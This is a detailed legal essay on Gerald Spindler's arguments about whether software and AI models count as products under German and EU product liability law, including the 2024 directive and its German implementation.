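# Gerald Spindler on software and AI as products in German and EU product liability law

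## Product liability law and Spindler's part in the software debate

Product liability is the part of private law that governs when the maker of a defective product must compensate someone the product has hurt. In the European Union it rests on Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 directive), which made producers liable without fault. Germany implemented it in 1989 through the Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz, ProdHaftG). Neither text mentions software, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether a computer program is legally a product. Gerald Spindler (1960–2023), a law professor at Göttingen, held from the late 1990s onwards that much standalone software already was. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 directive) explicitly includes software and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

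Suppose a hospital downloads a program that calculates drug doses for its infusion pumps. For one rare combination of drug and body weight, the program puts the decimal point in the wrong place. A nurse uses the figure, and the patient suffers permanent kidney damage. The hospital can sue the software company under their contract, but the patient has no contract with the company. She can sue the hospital, but that claim will probably fail if the staff had no reason to distrust the program. She would then have to seek compensation from the company.

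### Two routes to compensation

The older basis for claims is fault-based producer liability under § 823(1) of the German Civil Code (BGB). Anyone who deliberately or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom or property must pay for the damage. The courts have developed this rule into duties for manufacturers, who must take care in designing a product, making it and instructing its users, and must monitor it after sale.

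Normally the injured person has to prove negligence, which is nearly impossible from outside the company. The patient does not know who tested the dosing program, or whether anyone did. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with much of this problem in a 1968 case. A farmer had a vet vaccinate his chickens against fowl pest, but the vaccine contained live virus and the birds died. Like the patient, the farmer had no contract with the maker. The court refused to assume that one existed, but it shifted the burden of proof. Once the farmer had shown that the defect arose in the maker's own sphere, the maker had to prove that it was not at fault. So under § 823(1) the patient must show her injury, a defect that was already in the program when the company released it, and a causal link between the two. The company then has to prove that it was not negligent.

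The Product Liability Act is the second route. The patient again has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link (§ 1(4)), but not fault. A company that did everything right is still liable unless it can prove one of a few exceptions. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the company put the product into circulation. Another is the development-risk defence, which applies if the state of science and technology at that time did not allow the defect to be discovered.

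The fault-based route under § 823(1) and the no-fault route under the Act are more alike than they sound. The patient must prove nearly the same things under both, and a claimant can rely on both at once. The Act helps most when a single defective item slips through good quality control, because a careful manufacturer can then avoid liability under § 823(1) but not under the Act. Software seldom fails this way, since every copy carries the same code. The Act also covers companies that did not make the product, such as an importer that brought it into Europe or a firm that put its own brand on it.

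Whether software is a product matters only for the second route, the no-fault claim. Under § 823(1), a company that negligently injures someone is liable whether the injury was caused by a lawnmower, a program or bad advice. If a program is not a product, losing the no-fault claim is a real loss for the patient, who can still sue for negligence.

### Which harm counts

Both routes also leave much of the damage caused by bad software uncovered. The table compares the two routes with the rules in the German federal government's bill to implement the 2024 directive, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

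| Harm | § 823(1) BGB | Product Liability Act of 1989 | Bill of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and bodily injury | Yes | Yes, up to €85 million for all victims of the same defect | Yes, with no ceiling |
| Mental illness | Yes, as injury to health | Yes, as injury to health | Yes, in express words |
| Other property in private use | Yes | Yes, above the first €500 | Yes, from the first euro |
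| Other property in mixed use | Yes | Only if mainly private | Yes |
| Purely business property | Yes | No | No |
| Private data | Unsettled | Not listed | Yes |
| The defective product itself | In exceptional cases | No | No |
| Pure financial loss | No | No | No |

"Pure financial loss" means a loss of money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to a thing. The patient's lost wages and the cost of her care are not pure financial loss, because they follow from an injury to her health, and she can recover them under either § 823(1) or the Act. If the hospital switches off the faulty program and cancels a week of operations, its lost income is pure financial loss, and it has to rely on its contract to recover it. If the program burns out an infusion pump, the hospital can claim for the pump under § 823(1) if the company was negligent. It cannot claim under the Act, because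 the pump is business property.

The Product Liability Act therefore doesn't cover a program that miscalculates invoices or an outage that shuts a warehouse for two days, whether or not software counts as a product. The dispute Spindler joined is about personal injury and damage to private property, so it was fairly small in the 1990s, when a typical program ran on an office computer. It grew as programs moved into cars, medical devices and heating systems.

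Excluding damage to the defective product itself makes sense because a buyer who gets a bad product has received poor value for money, and contract law deals with that. The exclusion is awkward when one faulty part ruins the whole product. The Federal Court of Justice has let owners claim under § 823(1) in some such cases, starting in 1976 with a cheap float switch that failed and let an industrial cleaning machine burn. Under § 4 of the Bundesregierung's bill, the maker of a defective component is not liable without fault for damage that the component does to the product containing it. If control software wrecks a car, for example, the owner cannot use the new Act to make the software company pay for the car.

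Mental harm and data are the additions in the 2024 directive that get the most attention. The addition of mental harm changes German law little. The German bill counts "medically recognised" impairments of mental health, but not ordinary distress, as injuries to health, and German courts already treated diagnosable mental illness that way.

The bill's treatment of data is a bigger change. German law defines a "thing" as a physical object, so someone who lost a photo library to a faulty update had to argue that the update had damaged the disk. Under § 1 of the bill, the destruction or corruption of data is a separate harm, provided that the owner does not use the data for professional purposes. Under § 14, the owner can claim the cost of restoring it. The practical value of this claim is less clear. According to the directive's recitals, a person who can restore the files from a backup at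 no cost has not automatically suffered a material loss. If nobody can restore them, a court has to put a price on family photographs that have no market value.

The wording also treats property and data differently. Property is not covered if its owner uses it *exclusively* for professional purposes, but the exclusion for professionally used data omits the word "exclusively". If a defective program destroys a laptop that a freelance translator uses for both work and home, the translator can claim for the laptop but may get nothing for an address book on it that mixes clients and friends. The courts could interpret the two rules in the same way, but the text does not require them to.

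The bill would remove the liability ceiling, a change that has had less attention but could matter more for software than for most goods. Under § 10 of the 1989 Act, everyone killed or injured by the same defect in the same line of products shares a maximum of €85 million. A defect in a physical product may be confined to one batch, but a software defect is usually in every copy, so all victims anywhere would share that maximum. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) puts the end of the ceiling first in the subtitle of its notice to companies, *Product liability extended*, and also expects people to become more willing to sue.

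### Spindler's writings, 1998 to 2023

Spindler's work extended beyond software law. His chair at the University of Göttingen covered civil law, commercial and business law, comparative law, and multimedia and telecommunications law, according to the university's *Prof. Dr. jur. Gerald Spindler*. The Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law's *In remembrance of Gerald Spindler* (2023) lists company and capital markets law ahead of his work on the internet, IT and copyright. He sat on the institute's advisory board. He approached software as a private-law scholar, asking first how far the existing rules reach and only then whether new ones are necessary.

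His first important text in this debate is a 1998 article in the journal *MultiMedia und Recht* (MMR) on product liability without fault on the internet. Until then, programs had mostly come on disks, and one could at least call the disk a thing, but downloaded programs came without one.

In 2003 Spindler published a two-part article on liability for faulty information and faulty software with Lars Klöhn, who later wrote his obituary (Klöhn 2024). They wrote the article in response to two German reforms that had taken effect in 2002, one of the law of obligations and one of the law of damages. Before the damages reform, an injured person could not recover damages for pain and suffering under the Product Liability Act, which does not require fault, and had to prove a fault-based claim under § 823(1) of the Civil Code instead. This gave seriously injured people a strong reason to ignore the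 Act. After August 2002 the same damages for pain and suffering were available under both, so it mattered more whether the Act covered software.

The longest of these texts is Spindler's 2007 expert opinion for the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the German government's IT security agency. It covers the responsibilities of IT makers, users and the intermediaries between them. It is the fullest statement of his views on the law at the time, and it predates app stores and most cloud software.

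Two of Spindler's later pieces deal with machines that act with some independence. In the title of a 2015 article on robots, artificial intelligence and self-driving cars, he asks whether the law needs new categories of liability. A 2019 book chapter covers strict liability for robots and connected devices, including the liability of the people who use them. Strict liability can mean two things in German law. Under the Product Liability Act, liability does not depend on fault, but the claimant must still prove a defect. Under risk-based liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*), not even a defect is necessary. The keeper of a car, for example, is liable in this way for accidents the car causes, because cars are dangerous. Whether anything similar should apply to robots is a separate question from whether software is a product.

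His last notable contribution to this debate is a January 2023 paper on the European Commission's proposals of the previous September. He died on 11 September 2023, aged 62, thirteen months before the EU adopted the directive. His writing on the reform therefore concerns a draft, which Parliament and the member states then changed. Where the final text matches a position he had argued for years, the match alone is no evidence that he brought it about.

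### From the proposal to the German act

The Commission proposed a new product liability directive on 28 September 2022, together with an AI liability directive that it has since withdrawn. The EU adopted the product liability directive on 23 October 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Germany used nearly all of that time. The Ministry of Justice presented a draft on 11 September 2025, according to the DIHK, and the federal government (Bundesregierung) sent its bill to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 25 February 2026. The bill replaces the 1989 Act instead of amending it, and the government calls it the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989. The first reading followed on 4 March, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). The legal affairs committee held a public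 hearing on 13 April, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2026).

The Bundestag's announcement, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), listed the final vote for 8 October 2026, after the committee's report and recommendation. The Bundestag passed the act that week, according to a press release from the coalition's side, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The paragraph numbers and wording quoted above come from the government's February version and may differ in the act, because committees often change bills.

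After the Bundestag passes an act, it goes to the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states. The Federal President must then sign it, and it must be published in the Federal Law Gazette. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article published on the technology site ifun.de on 1 December, gives 9 December as the day the new rules start to apply in Germany. That fits the EU deadline, though a technology site is weaker authority for the date than the Gazette. These steps matter because an EU directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Until a German act is in force, a patient cannot sue a software company under the new rules, even if the EU deadline has passed.

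According to PwC Deutschland, the bill applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, so the Act of 1989 will still govern earlier products. If a hospital bought a dosing program in November 2026, the program would stay under the old Act, where claims lapse only ten years after the producer put the product into circulation. German courts could therefore still be deciding in the mid-2030s whether such a program is a product under that Act.

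## When software counts as a product

Section 2 of the Product Liability Act defines a product as any movable thing, even if it forms part of something else, or electricity. Article 2 of the 1985 directive has the same two categories. Spindler therefore had to show that a program can be a movable thing, even though a company can send it over a telephone line. He made the case in paragraphs 190 to 192 of his 2007 study for the BSI.

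### The argument from storage

Spindler started from the idea, already used by German courts, that a program and the disc it is stored on form a single thing. In her 2019 dissertation, *Software als „Gegenstand“ der Produkthaftung*, Anne-Kathrin Müller traces this idea to a sales case that the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1987. A customer had bought a computer system whose software proved unusable, and wanted the money back. The rules on defective goods applied to things. The court admitted that the value of software lies in the information and that software faults rarely have anything to do with the disc, but it still relied on the disc to treat the software as a thing.

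Spindler then argued from the Act's purpose, which is to protect people from unsafe products. Suppose two hospitals buy the same dosing program, one on a disc and one as a download, and the same misplaced decimal point injures a patient in each. He thought the Act's protection could not depend on how the program was delivered. In his view, if the user has a lasting copy of the download, the program and its storage medium form one movable thing, just as they do with a disc.

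Spindler compared downloading software to buying flat-pack furniture, which is still the manufacturer's product even though the buyer puts it together at home. The comparison deals well with the objection that no finished thing existed when the company sent the file. It is weaker in that the furniture company supplies the boards, whereas a hospital that downloads software already owns the hard disk and the software company sends only signals. Much of the dispute about downloads concerns this difference.

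In his 1998 article, Spindler considered treating software as electricity, since a download arrives as electrical signals, but rejected the idea. Müller reports that he pointed out that the definition of a product names electricity on its own, with no wording that would bring in other goods. The Council records she consulted support him. The negotiators added electricity only in 1981, reportedly at Italy's request, because national laws disagreed about whether it was a thing. A Council note of July 1985 limited the word to faults in generating electricity, which would not include a software dosing error, and excluded external influences after the current enters the grid.

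Spindler's argument did not extend to hosted software. A hospital that opens a dosing program in a browser gets no lasting copy, because the program runs on someone else's machine. Spindler classed this use as a service, which the German Product Liability Act does not cover.

### The critics

Some lawyers denied that software was a product even when it was stored on a disc. Redeker argued that storing a program on a medium does not turn the program into a thing, and Taschner and Frietsch also regarded software as intangible. They have a point, since the 1987 court located the fault in the immaterial part. But Spindler's argument did not require the program alone to be a thing. The Act's test is whether the thing is safe, and a disc that makes a computer recommend ten times the right dose is unsafe even if it has no physical flaw.

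Oechsler considered software a product when it was supplied on a disc, but not when it was downloaded. He thought the Product Liability Act left no room for a wider concept of a thing than the physical one in § 90 BGB. The 1985 directive fully harmonises the law, so Germany may not extend liability beyond it. He also thought a physical test was necessary to distinguish products from services. He considered it irrelevant that downloaded software is just as dangerous as software on a disc.

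Müller argues that § 90 cannot settle the meaning of "movable thing", because the phrase is a term of EU law here. The EU Court gives such terms their own meaning unless the legislation refers to national law, which the directive does not do on this point. This seems right, and Oechsler's own argument then counts against him. If the directive harmonises fully, a German definition that is too narrow breaches it just as much as one that is too wide.

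Even without § 90, the question remains open, because the EU Court could have chosen a physical concept of its own. Müller argues from the directive's aims, consumer protection and a working single market, that all tradable goods are movable things. On that view, software doesn't have to be on a disk to count as a product. Gerhard Wagner, a Berlin law professor, had long required some physical embodiment but moved toward this view. By 2017, according to Müller, he was calling the data carrier a "Krücke" (crutch).

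Most German authors agreed with Spindler that the Act covered downloads, though for differing reasons. A side dispute over whether custom-made programs count as well as standard ones had also largely faded. But three decades after the Act was passed, Müller found no German court decision on whether software is a product under § 2.

### Could the argument stop at hosted software?

Spindler's appeal to purpose is hard to reconcile with his own limit. If protection can't depend on whether software is delivered by disc or wire, it probably shouldn't depend on whose hard disk holds the program either. A patient injured by a hospital's dosing program doesn't know whether it runs on site or in a data centre in Ireland. Rott (2018) makes this point about digital services generally in *Rechtspolitischer Handlungsbedarf im Haftungsrecht, insbesondere für digitale Anwendungen*, an opinion for the German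 consumer federation. For consumers the harm is the same, and they often cannot tell whether the software was faulty or the provider misused it.

But Rott wanted a *new* rule for digital services. He thought existing law already covered stored software, even when a service provider uses it and the consumer never holds the device. He did not think consumer protection alone could turn a service into a product. That supports Spindler, since a law's purpose can help courts choose between two meanings of "thing" but can't remove the requirement that there be a thing.

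Spindler required software to be stored at the user's end, but this condition does not follow from the idea that program and disk are one thing. A hosted program is also stored on a disk, at the provider's end. Wagner had at one time accepted this as sufficient embodiment. In 2006, a year before the BSI study, the Federal Court of Justice treated hosted software as a rented thing for contract purposes because the program was stored on a physical medium. Spindler could therefore have treated hosted software as a product without giving up the embodiment requirement.

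The EU Court's 2001 *Veedfald* judgment casts doubt on one possible defence of the condition, that a provider who keeps the program has never put it into circulation. A Danish hospital had produced a fluid for flushing donor organs, and another hospital run by the same authority used it on a kidney, which was ruined. The court held that the fluid had been put into circulation even though it had never been on sale. It is unclear whether the court would have said the same of a program on a server.

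A better defence relies on the difference between products and services. A manufacturer gives up control of a machine when it sells it, so the law expects the machine to be safe by then. A provider that runs the program itself can still intervene, and one might judge it by how carefully it does so. Wagner (2023), in *Produkthaftung für das digitale Zeitalter*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from control. He argues that liability for autonomous digital systems should fall on whoever can still influence the system and make it safer. The provider of hosted software fits that description more clearly than the provider of downloaded software.

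Spindler did not always require embodiment. In paragraph 218 of the BSI study, he discusses product safety law, which lets authorities act against dangerous products before anyone is hurt. There he makes the treatment of software depend on the danger it poses. The two views are compatible because safety law and the Product Liability Act use different definitions and serve different ends. But the contrast suggests that storage mattered to him because the liability statute refers to things, and had little to do with how dangerous software is. His storage requirement is a fair reading of the wording, but the purpose he relied on gives it little support.

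### The definition in the 2024 directive

Article 4(1) of the 2024 directive still defines products mainly as movable things, but it explicitly includes software, along with electricity and digital manufacturing files such as 3D-printing plans. It does not define software. Recital 13 gives operating systems, firmware, computer programs and AI systems as examples, and treats software as a product whether it is supplied on a device, through a network or as "software as a service".

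Both sides of the old debate can find some support in this. The legislature named software expressly, as it had electricity, which suggests that the general words were not enough. Wagner likewise described the Commission's draft as extending the product concept. But according to the recital, "it should be clarified in this Directive that software is a product", which implies that software was already covered. None of this binds a court applying the 1989 Act to an older program.

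Under recital 17, the new directive still does not apply to services as such, so courts must now draw the difficult line between software as a service, which is a product, and a service that somebody performs with software. The European Law Institute, an independent association, proposes in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) to ask who is really using the program. It compares a person who buys a car with one who takes a taxi, and suggests looking at who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the data, and who checks the result first.

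The dosing program shows how far the readings differ. Redeker stands here for those who denied that software is ever a thing.

| How the hospital gets the program | Spindler | Oechsler | Redeker | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into an infusion pump | Product | Product | Only the pump is a product | Product |
| On a disc | Product | Product | Not a product | Product |
| As a download | Product | Not a product | Not a product | Product |
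| Through a browser | Service | Not a product | Not a product | Product, if the hospital is the user |

If the program is built into the pump, the patient can sue the pump's manufacturer under every reading, because a pump that overdoses people is a defective physical product. The readings differ on whether she can also sue a separate software company as the maker of a component, which matters if the pump manufacturer is bankrupt.

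In the browser case, the hospital chose the program, its nurses open it when they like, they type in the patient's weight, and they see the figure first. All four criteria point to the hospital as user, so the program is a product. If the hospital instead phones an outside pharmacy whose staff run the program and call back with a dose, the pharmacy provides a service. The company that made the pharmacy's software can still be liable for it, and if the pharmacy wrote the program itself, the *Veedfald* reasoning might make it liable as a manufacturer. The European Law Institute leaves open whether that reasoning works when program and service are closely interwoven.

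### AI models on a local machine and over a network

Suppose the hospital uses an AI model to suggest doses. The model is a large file of numbers learned from data, together with a program that runs it. If the hospital downloads both to its own server, it has a lasting copy, which is a product under Spindler's test. Oechsler would not count it as a product, because it came over a network, but he would count the same model preinstalled on a workstation as part of a product. Redeker never regards the model as a thing in its own right. The 2024 directive covers it, since AI systems are among the examples in recital 13.

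If the hospital sends its questions to the same model on the developer's servers, this is a service under Spindler's test. The patient then has no strict liability claim against the developer under the old Act, even though the model, the question and the wrong answer are identical. The older readings he argued against would not help her either. Under the new directive she probably has a claim, for the same reasons as with the browser program.

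Many products combine the two, for example a phone app that passes questions to a remote model. On Spindler's reading the app is a product, but a wrong answer would come from the remote model. The new directive defines a "related service" as a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, and treats it as a component if the product's manufacturer controls it. The European Law Institute considers treating a whole online service as a component of its app, but concedes that the EU Court might find this far-fetched.

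Spindler's later writings give little sign that he changed his mind about storage. Müller cites Spindler's 2015 article on robots and self-driving cars for the view that product liability is the "Achilles heel" of the subject, but that view is more about the importance of the rules than their scope. Spindler's 2023 paper discusses a draft that explicitly named software, so it is weak evidence of how he would have read the old law by then. Applying his 2007 test to a modern AI model is therefore an extrapolation, though a fairly mechanical one.

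### Software and mere information

The new directive does not treat information as a product. Recital 13 excludes the content of e-books and media files, and "mere source code". The background is the 2021 *Krone* judgment (C-65/20). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The EU Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

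*Krone* shows that storage on a physical medium is not enough by itself to make something a product, which is a problem for anyone who relies on embodiment. The advice was lastingly embodied in paper that the reader had bought, and the advice still didn't count as a product. A defender of Spindler would have to add that a program makes a machine do something, while a printed tip does nothing until a person acts on it. Müller draws a similar line when she classes software as an "active" information good. The distinction works for a program that controls a pump, but less well for one that shows a number to a nurse, who then sets the pump.

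Chatbots make this problem worse because they produce only information. The European Law Institute addresses this with variations on the horseradish case. If a social media platform merely displays a recipe in which a user mistyped the treatment time, the recipe counts as information, as it would in a newspaper. If the platform's AI system writes the recipe and gets the time wrong, the harm comes from how the software works, and the exclusion for information does not apply. The same holds if the system selects the one wrong recipe among many correct ones because faulty training biased it toward long treatment times.

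Under this approach, a chatbot that consumers use directly is a product. The institute's clearest example is a companion chatbot that urges a lonely user towards suicide. The user starts the conversation, writes the messages and reads the replies, so three of the four criteria are easily met. The criterion about choosing the software is less clearly met, since a provider may replace the model without telling anyone. That probably doesn't change the result, but it makes the comparison with cars and taxis imperfect.

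The institute calls its view tentative, and a chatbot company could reasonably argue against it that the recital excludes information without specifying whether a person or a machine must have composed it. But that reading would exempt much of the software the rule covers, because dosing programs, navigation systems and skin cancer apps also harm people through what they display. This second argument seems stronger, since the same recital expressly includes AI systems, though the EU Court will have to decide.

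### Open-source software

Free programs that volunteers write and publish need separate treatment, because volunteers can hardly insure against claims from strangers. Article 2(2) of the 2024 directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a program into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the program's defects. A developer who charges for the software acts commercially. A developer who takes users' personal data in return generally does too, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

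Spindler discussed open-source software in paragraph 200 of the BSI study, under the old Act, which has no special rule for it. Under his storage test, an installed program is a movable thing whether or not anyone paid for it. Volunteers therefore have to rely on the exception in § 1(2) no. 3 of the Act, which has two conditions. The producer must not have made the product for sale or any other distribution with an economic purpose, and must not have made or distributed it in the course of a professional activity. A student who publishes a dosing calculator as a hobby meets both conditions, but a programmer who writes the same calculator as part of a job fails the second, even if the employer gives it away.

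The old and new rules will often lead to the same result, but a volunteer programmer faces a harder task in court under the old Act, because § 1(2) no. 3 is a defence and the programmer has to prove both of its conditions. The new directive excludes non-commercial open-source software from its scope and does not specify who must prove that a project was non-commercial. This could matter for AI models that a company publishes free of charge while selling access to a hosted version. The company would have trouble showing that the free release had no economic purpose, and a patient would have good grounds for arguing that it was part of the company's commercial activity.

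## Defects, learning systems and errors nobody could detect

Even if a program is a product, its maker is liable without fault only if the program was defective. Under § 3 of the Product Liability Act, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect, considering how the maker presents it, how people are likely to use it and when it came onto the market. A program can therefore meet its maker's specification and still be defective. For example, a dosing program is defective if it correctly follows a specification that sets an adult dose for children.

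German lawyers distinguish between manufacturing defects, where one item departs from the plan; design defects, where the plan itself is bad; and faulty instructions. Spindler thought design defects mattered most for software because all copies share the same code.

A software error is usually a design defect, because it is present in every copy of the program. This can make it easier for victims to prove a defect. In its 2015 *Boston Scientific* judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that pacemakers and defibrillators from a series with an abnormal risk of failure could all count as defective, without proof that the individual device was faulty. That reasoning could easily be extended to identical copies of a program. But the classification also hurts victims, because the development-risk defence covers design defects and not manufacturing defects. Germany's Federal Court of Justice drew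 that line in 1995, in a case about a child injured by an exploding mineral water bottle. A bottler is therefore liable for a hairline crack that no inspection could have found, while a software company can at least try the defence for nearly every error it ships.

### Security holes and hackers

In paragraphs 119 and 122 to 126 of the BSI study, Spindler applied these categories to security holes. He treated a hole known at the program's release as a design defect, even if someone had reported it only once and in confidence. If it could only be discovered later, he called it a development error. In paragraph 200 he concluded that many bugs never lead to no-fault liability.

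His treatment of confidential reports may be stricter than EU law. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU Court held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge of the time, regardless of industry practice, but that this knowledge must have been accessible. A company that received the report had access to it, but if a researcher had told only a government agency, the company could reasonably argue that the knowledge was not accessible to it.

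The defence doesn't cover bugs that nobody had noticed but that a competent review would have found, because it depends on what was objectively possible to discover, not on what the company actually checked. Many ordinary security holes are of this kind, such as when a program accepts more input than it has reserved memory for. Spindler's conclusion is more convincing for errors that appear only in rare combinations of programs and hardware. Nobody can test every combination, and little of the defence would remain if courts ignored this.

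When a program has a security hole, the harm is usually done by a third party who exploits it. If an attacker breaks into the dosing program and doubles every dose, the attacker's contribution does not reduce the company's liability (§ 6(2) of the 1989 Act). Article 13(1) of the 2024 directive keeps this rule, and the directive's recitals mention attackers who exploit a vulnerability. The patient still has to show that the program was less secure than people could expect, which is hard because no program withstands every attacker. Article 7 of the directive helps her by making safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements part of the test for defectiveness.

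SWP (2026), a German foreign policy institute, argues that software makers have little incentive to fix security holes, and wants the German government to push for comprehensive European product liability for software. Product liability can supply only part of that incentive, because much of the damage from hacking is business interruption and other financial loss, which the 2024 directive does not cover.

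### A system that learns the wrong dose

Learning systems do not fit easily within the concept of a design defect because their behaviour can change after sale. In *Selbststeuernde Fahrzeuge*, a lecture on self-driving cars, Spindler (2016) described software that adapts to new surroundings and the driver's preferences but cannot fundamentally reprogram itself. Its makers cannot fix every parameter in advance. He thought perfect code was already impossible and that learning made the problem worse. Under fault-based liability, he demanded an especially high standard of design from carmakers but did not consider them liable for development errors or unforeseeable dangers.

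Suppose a dosing system adapts its suggestions to each hospital. An old pump on one ward delivers a fifth less than it displays, so the nurses get used to entering a quarter more than the system suggests. The system learns from their corrections and raises its suggestions by a quarter. When the hospital replaces the pump, the next patient gets an overdose.

If the defect is the raised suggestion, it did not exist at release, and § 1(2) no. 2 of the 1989 Act frees a producer from liability if the defect probably arose later. A negligence claim could also fail. Wendt and Oberlaender (2016) think that a developer is not at fault if it could not foresee a malfunction, for instance because the system had learned it from unusual user behaviour.

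But the defect could also lie in the way the system learns. It treats every correction as medical knowledge, and nothing stops its doses from drifting above the published maximum. Those flaws were in every copy from the first day. Spindler's remark that such software can't fundamentally reprogram itself supports this reading, because the designers chose how the system learns and within what limits.

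Nobody could have foreseen the worn-out pump, but the company could have foreseen that users would sometimes teach the system something wrong. German case law suggests that this is enough to defeat the company's development-risk defence. In a 2009 case about side airbags that had inflated without a collision, the Federal Court of Justice held that the defence concerns the general risk of error that comes with the chosen design, not the specific fault. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission similarly proposed denying the defence where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2022) describes the group's report as a basis for the EU's later work.

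Taken to its limit, this reasoning is too broad. Learning systems are known to sometimes learn the wrong thing, so every harmful response would be foreseeable in general terms and the defence would never apply to such systems. The patient would still have to show a defect, which requires some standard for how well a system should learn.

Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal*, sees a risk that courts will hold programs built from explicit rules to stricter safety standards than machine learning. The risk is plausible because an expert can point to a wrong rule but can hardly find a wrong number among the millions in a trained model. A company could then reduce its liability by choosing the technology that is harder to inspect. Courts could counter this by treating the choice of technology as part of the product's design. For example, a company that uses a learning system to set drug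 doses should have to justify that choice if a fixed dosing table would have worked as well.

### Compared with whom?

Suppose staff working without software make 10 harmful errors in 100,000 doses, dosing system A makes 4 and its rival B makes 2. A is safe compared with the staff but twice as dangerous as B. If a court looks only at the accident before it, A may seem defective because any nurse would have noticed that particular mistake, even though A makes six fewer errors than the staff over the same number of doses.

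Gerhard Wagner rejects that last approach. In "Robot Liability", his chapter in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, 2019), he argues that a system should be judged as a whole, so an accident that a human would have avoided does not prove a defect. He also warns that if every system were measured against the market leader, all the others would be defective. Article 7(3) of the 2024 directive partly addresses that worry by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A patient harmed by A would have to show that A's maker could reasonably have built in whatever makes B safer.

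Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a French private law scholar writing in the same volume, doubts that the concept of defect works for AI at all. In his view, courts are badly placed to assess an algorithm's design, and comparing it with humans or other algorithms raises the difficulties just described. He would prefer compensation rules for particular kinds of accident, like those for road traffic.

Wagner's approach works in the pump example because a cap on how far the system may drift is an obvious and cheap improvement. Borghetti's doubts are stronger when a system gives one terrible answer among thousands of good ones and no expert can name a design that would have avoided it. Spindler's high standard of design would not help in that case either, because someone would still have to say what the makers should have done differently.

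### Learning and time under the 2024 directive

Article 7(2) of the 2024 directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. This supports the view that the defect lies in the design of the learning process.

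The directive also changes the date as of which a court judges the product. Under the 1985 directive, that was the day the producer put it into circulation. Now, if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that day, the date is when it gives up control. Being able to supply updates is enough for control. Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that a defect arose after release if software within its control caused the defect. So if the dosing company can still update its system, it has no defence in showing that the system learned the overdose after delivery.

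Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defence but changes its timing too. The manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect, either at release or while the manufacturer kept control of the product. This removes much of the protection that software companies had under Spindler's category of development errors, as the table shows for a company that can still supply updates.

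| What went wrong | Spindler's reading of the old law | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Security hole known at release | Design defect | Defect |
| Hole discoverable only after release | Development error, no strict liability | Defence fails once discovery becomes possible |
| Harmful response learned after release | No liability for unforeseeable dangers | Late origin is no defence |
| Error that nobody could ever have discovered | Development error, no strict liability | Defence still available |

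The third row leaves one problem open, because Article 11(2) removes the defence that a fault arose late but not the defence that nobody could discover it. A company could accept that its system learned something harmful while under its control and still argue that this was undetectable with the scientific knowledge of the time. Recital 32 points against that argument, but a recital can't override an article. The German approach, which asks whether the general risk could be discovered, would probably defeat the argument if the EU Court adopts it.

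Under Article 18, member states may keep existing rules that hold producers liable even for undiscoverable defects. They may introduce new ones only for specific categories of product, and only if the rules are proportionate and justified by a public interest. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg had entirely excluded the defence that a defect could not have been discovered. Germany has long held makers of medicines liable for such defects, but the government's bill keeps the defence for software.

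### Proving what happened inside the system

Spindler noted in paragraph 201 of the BSI study that victims still had to prove the defect and the causal link, even under the no-fault Act. Classifying software as a product did not help a patient find out why it had suggested a particular dose. In the 2016 lecture, he thought that prima facie evidence, which lets a court infer the cause from a typical course of events, would probably help victims of faulty car software. More generally, he wanted to reverse the burden of proof and to have machines log what they do.

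The 2024 directive eases the claimant's burden of proof without reversing it. Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. This is a considerable change in Germany, where parties have had only limited rights to see each other's documents.

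If the company doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. For complex technology, if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

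In the pump example, the patient would ask for the record of the system's suggestions and the nurses' corrections. If the company has it, she can probably show the drift. But Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, and the record may be on the hospital's server, or the system may never have kept one. The rule on excessive difficulty might then still allow her claim to succeed. A court can't order a company to hand over a record that nobody made, and Spindler's demand for logs addressed that gap.

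### Liability without a defect

Risk-based liability, which § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) imposes on the keepers of cars, avoids most of these questions. Spindler saw no reason to exempt keepers of self-driving cars from it. The rule was introduced because people were using a dangerous technology they could not fully control, and that reason applies to learning software at least as well as it did to early engines. Bystanders can hardly protect themselves, and the keeper decides whether to use the car.

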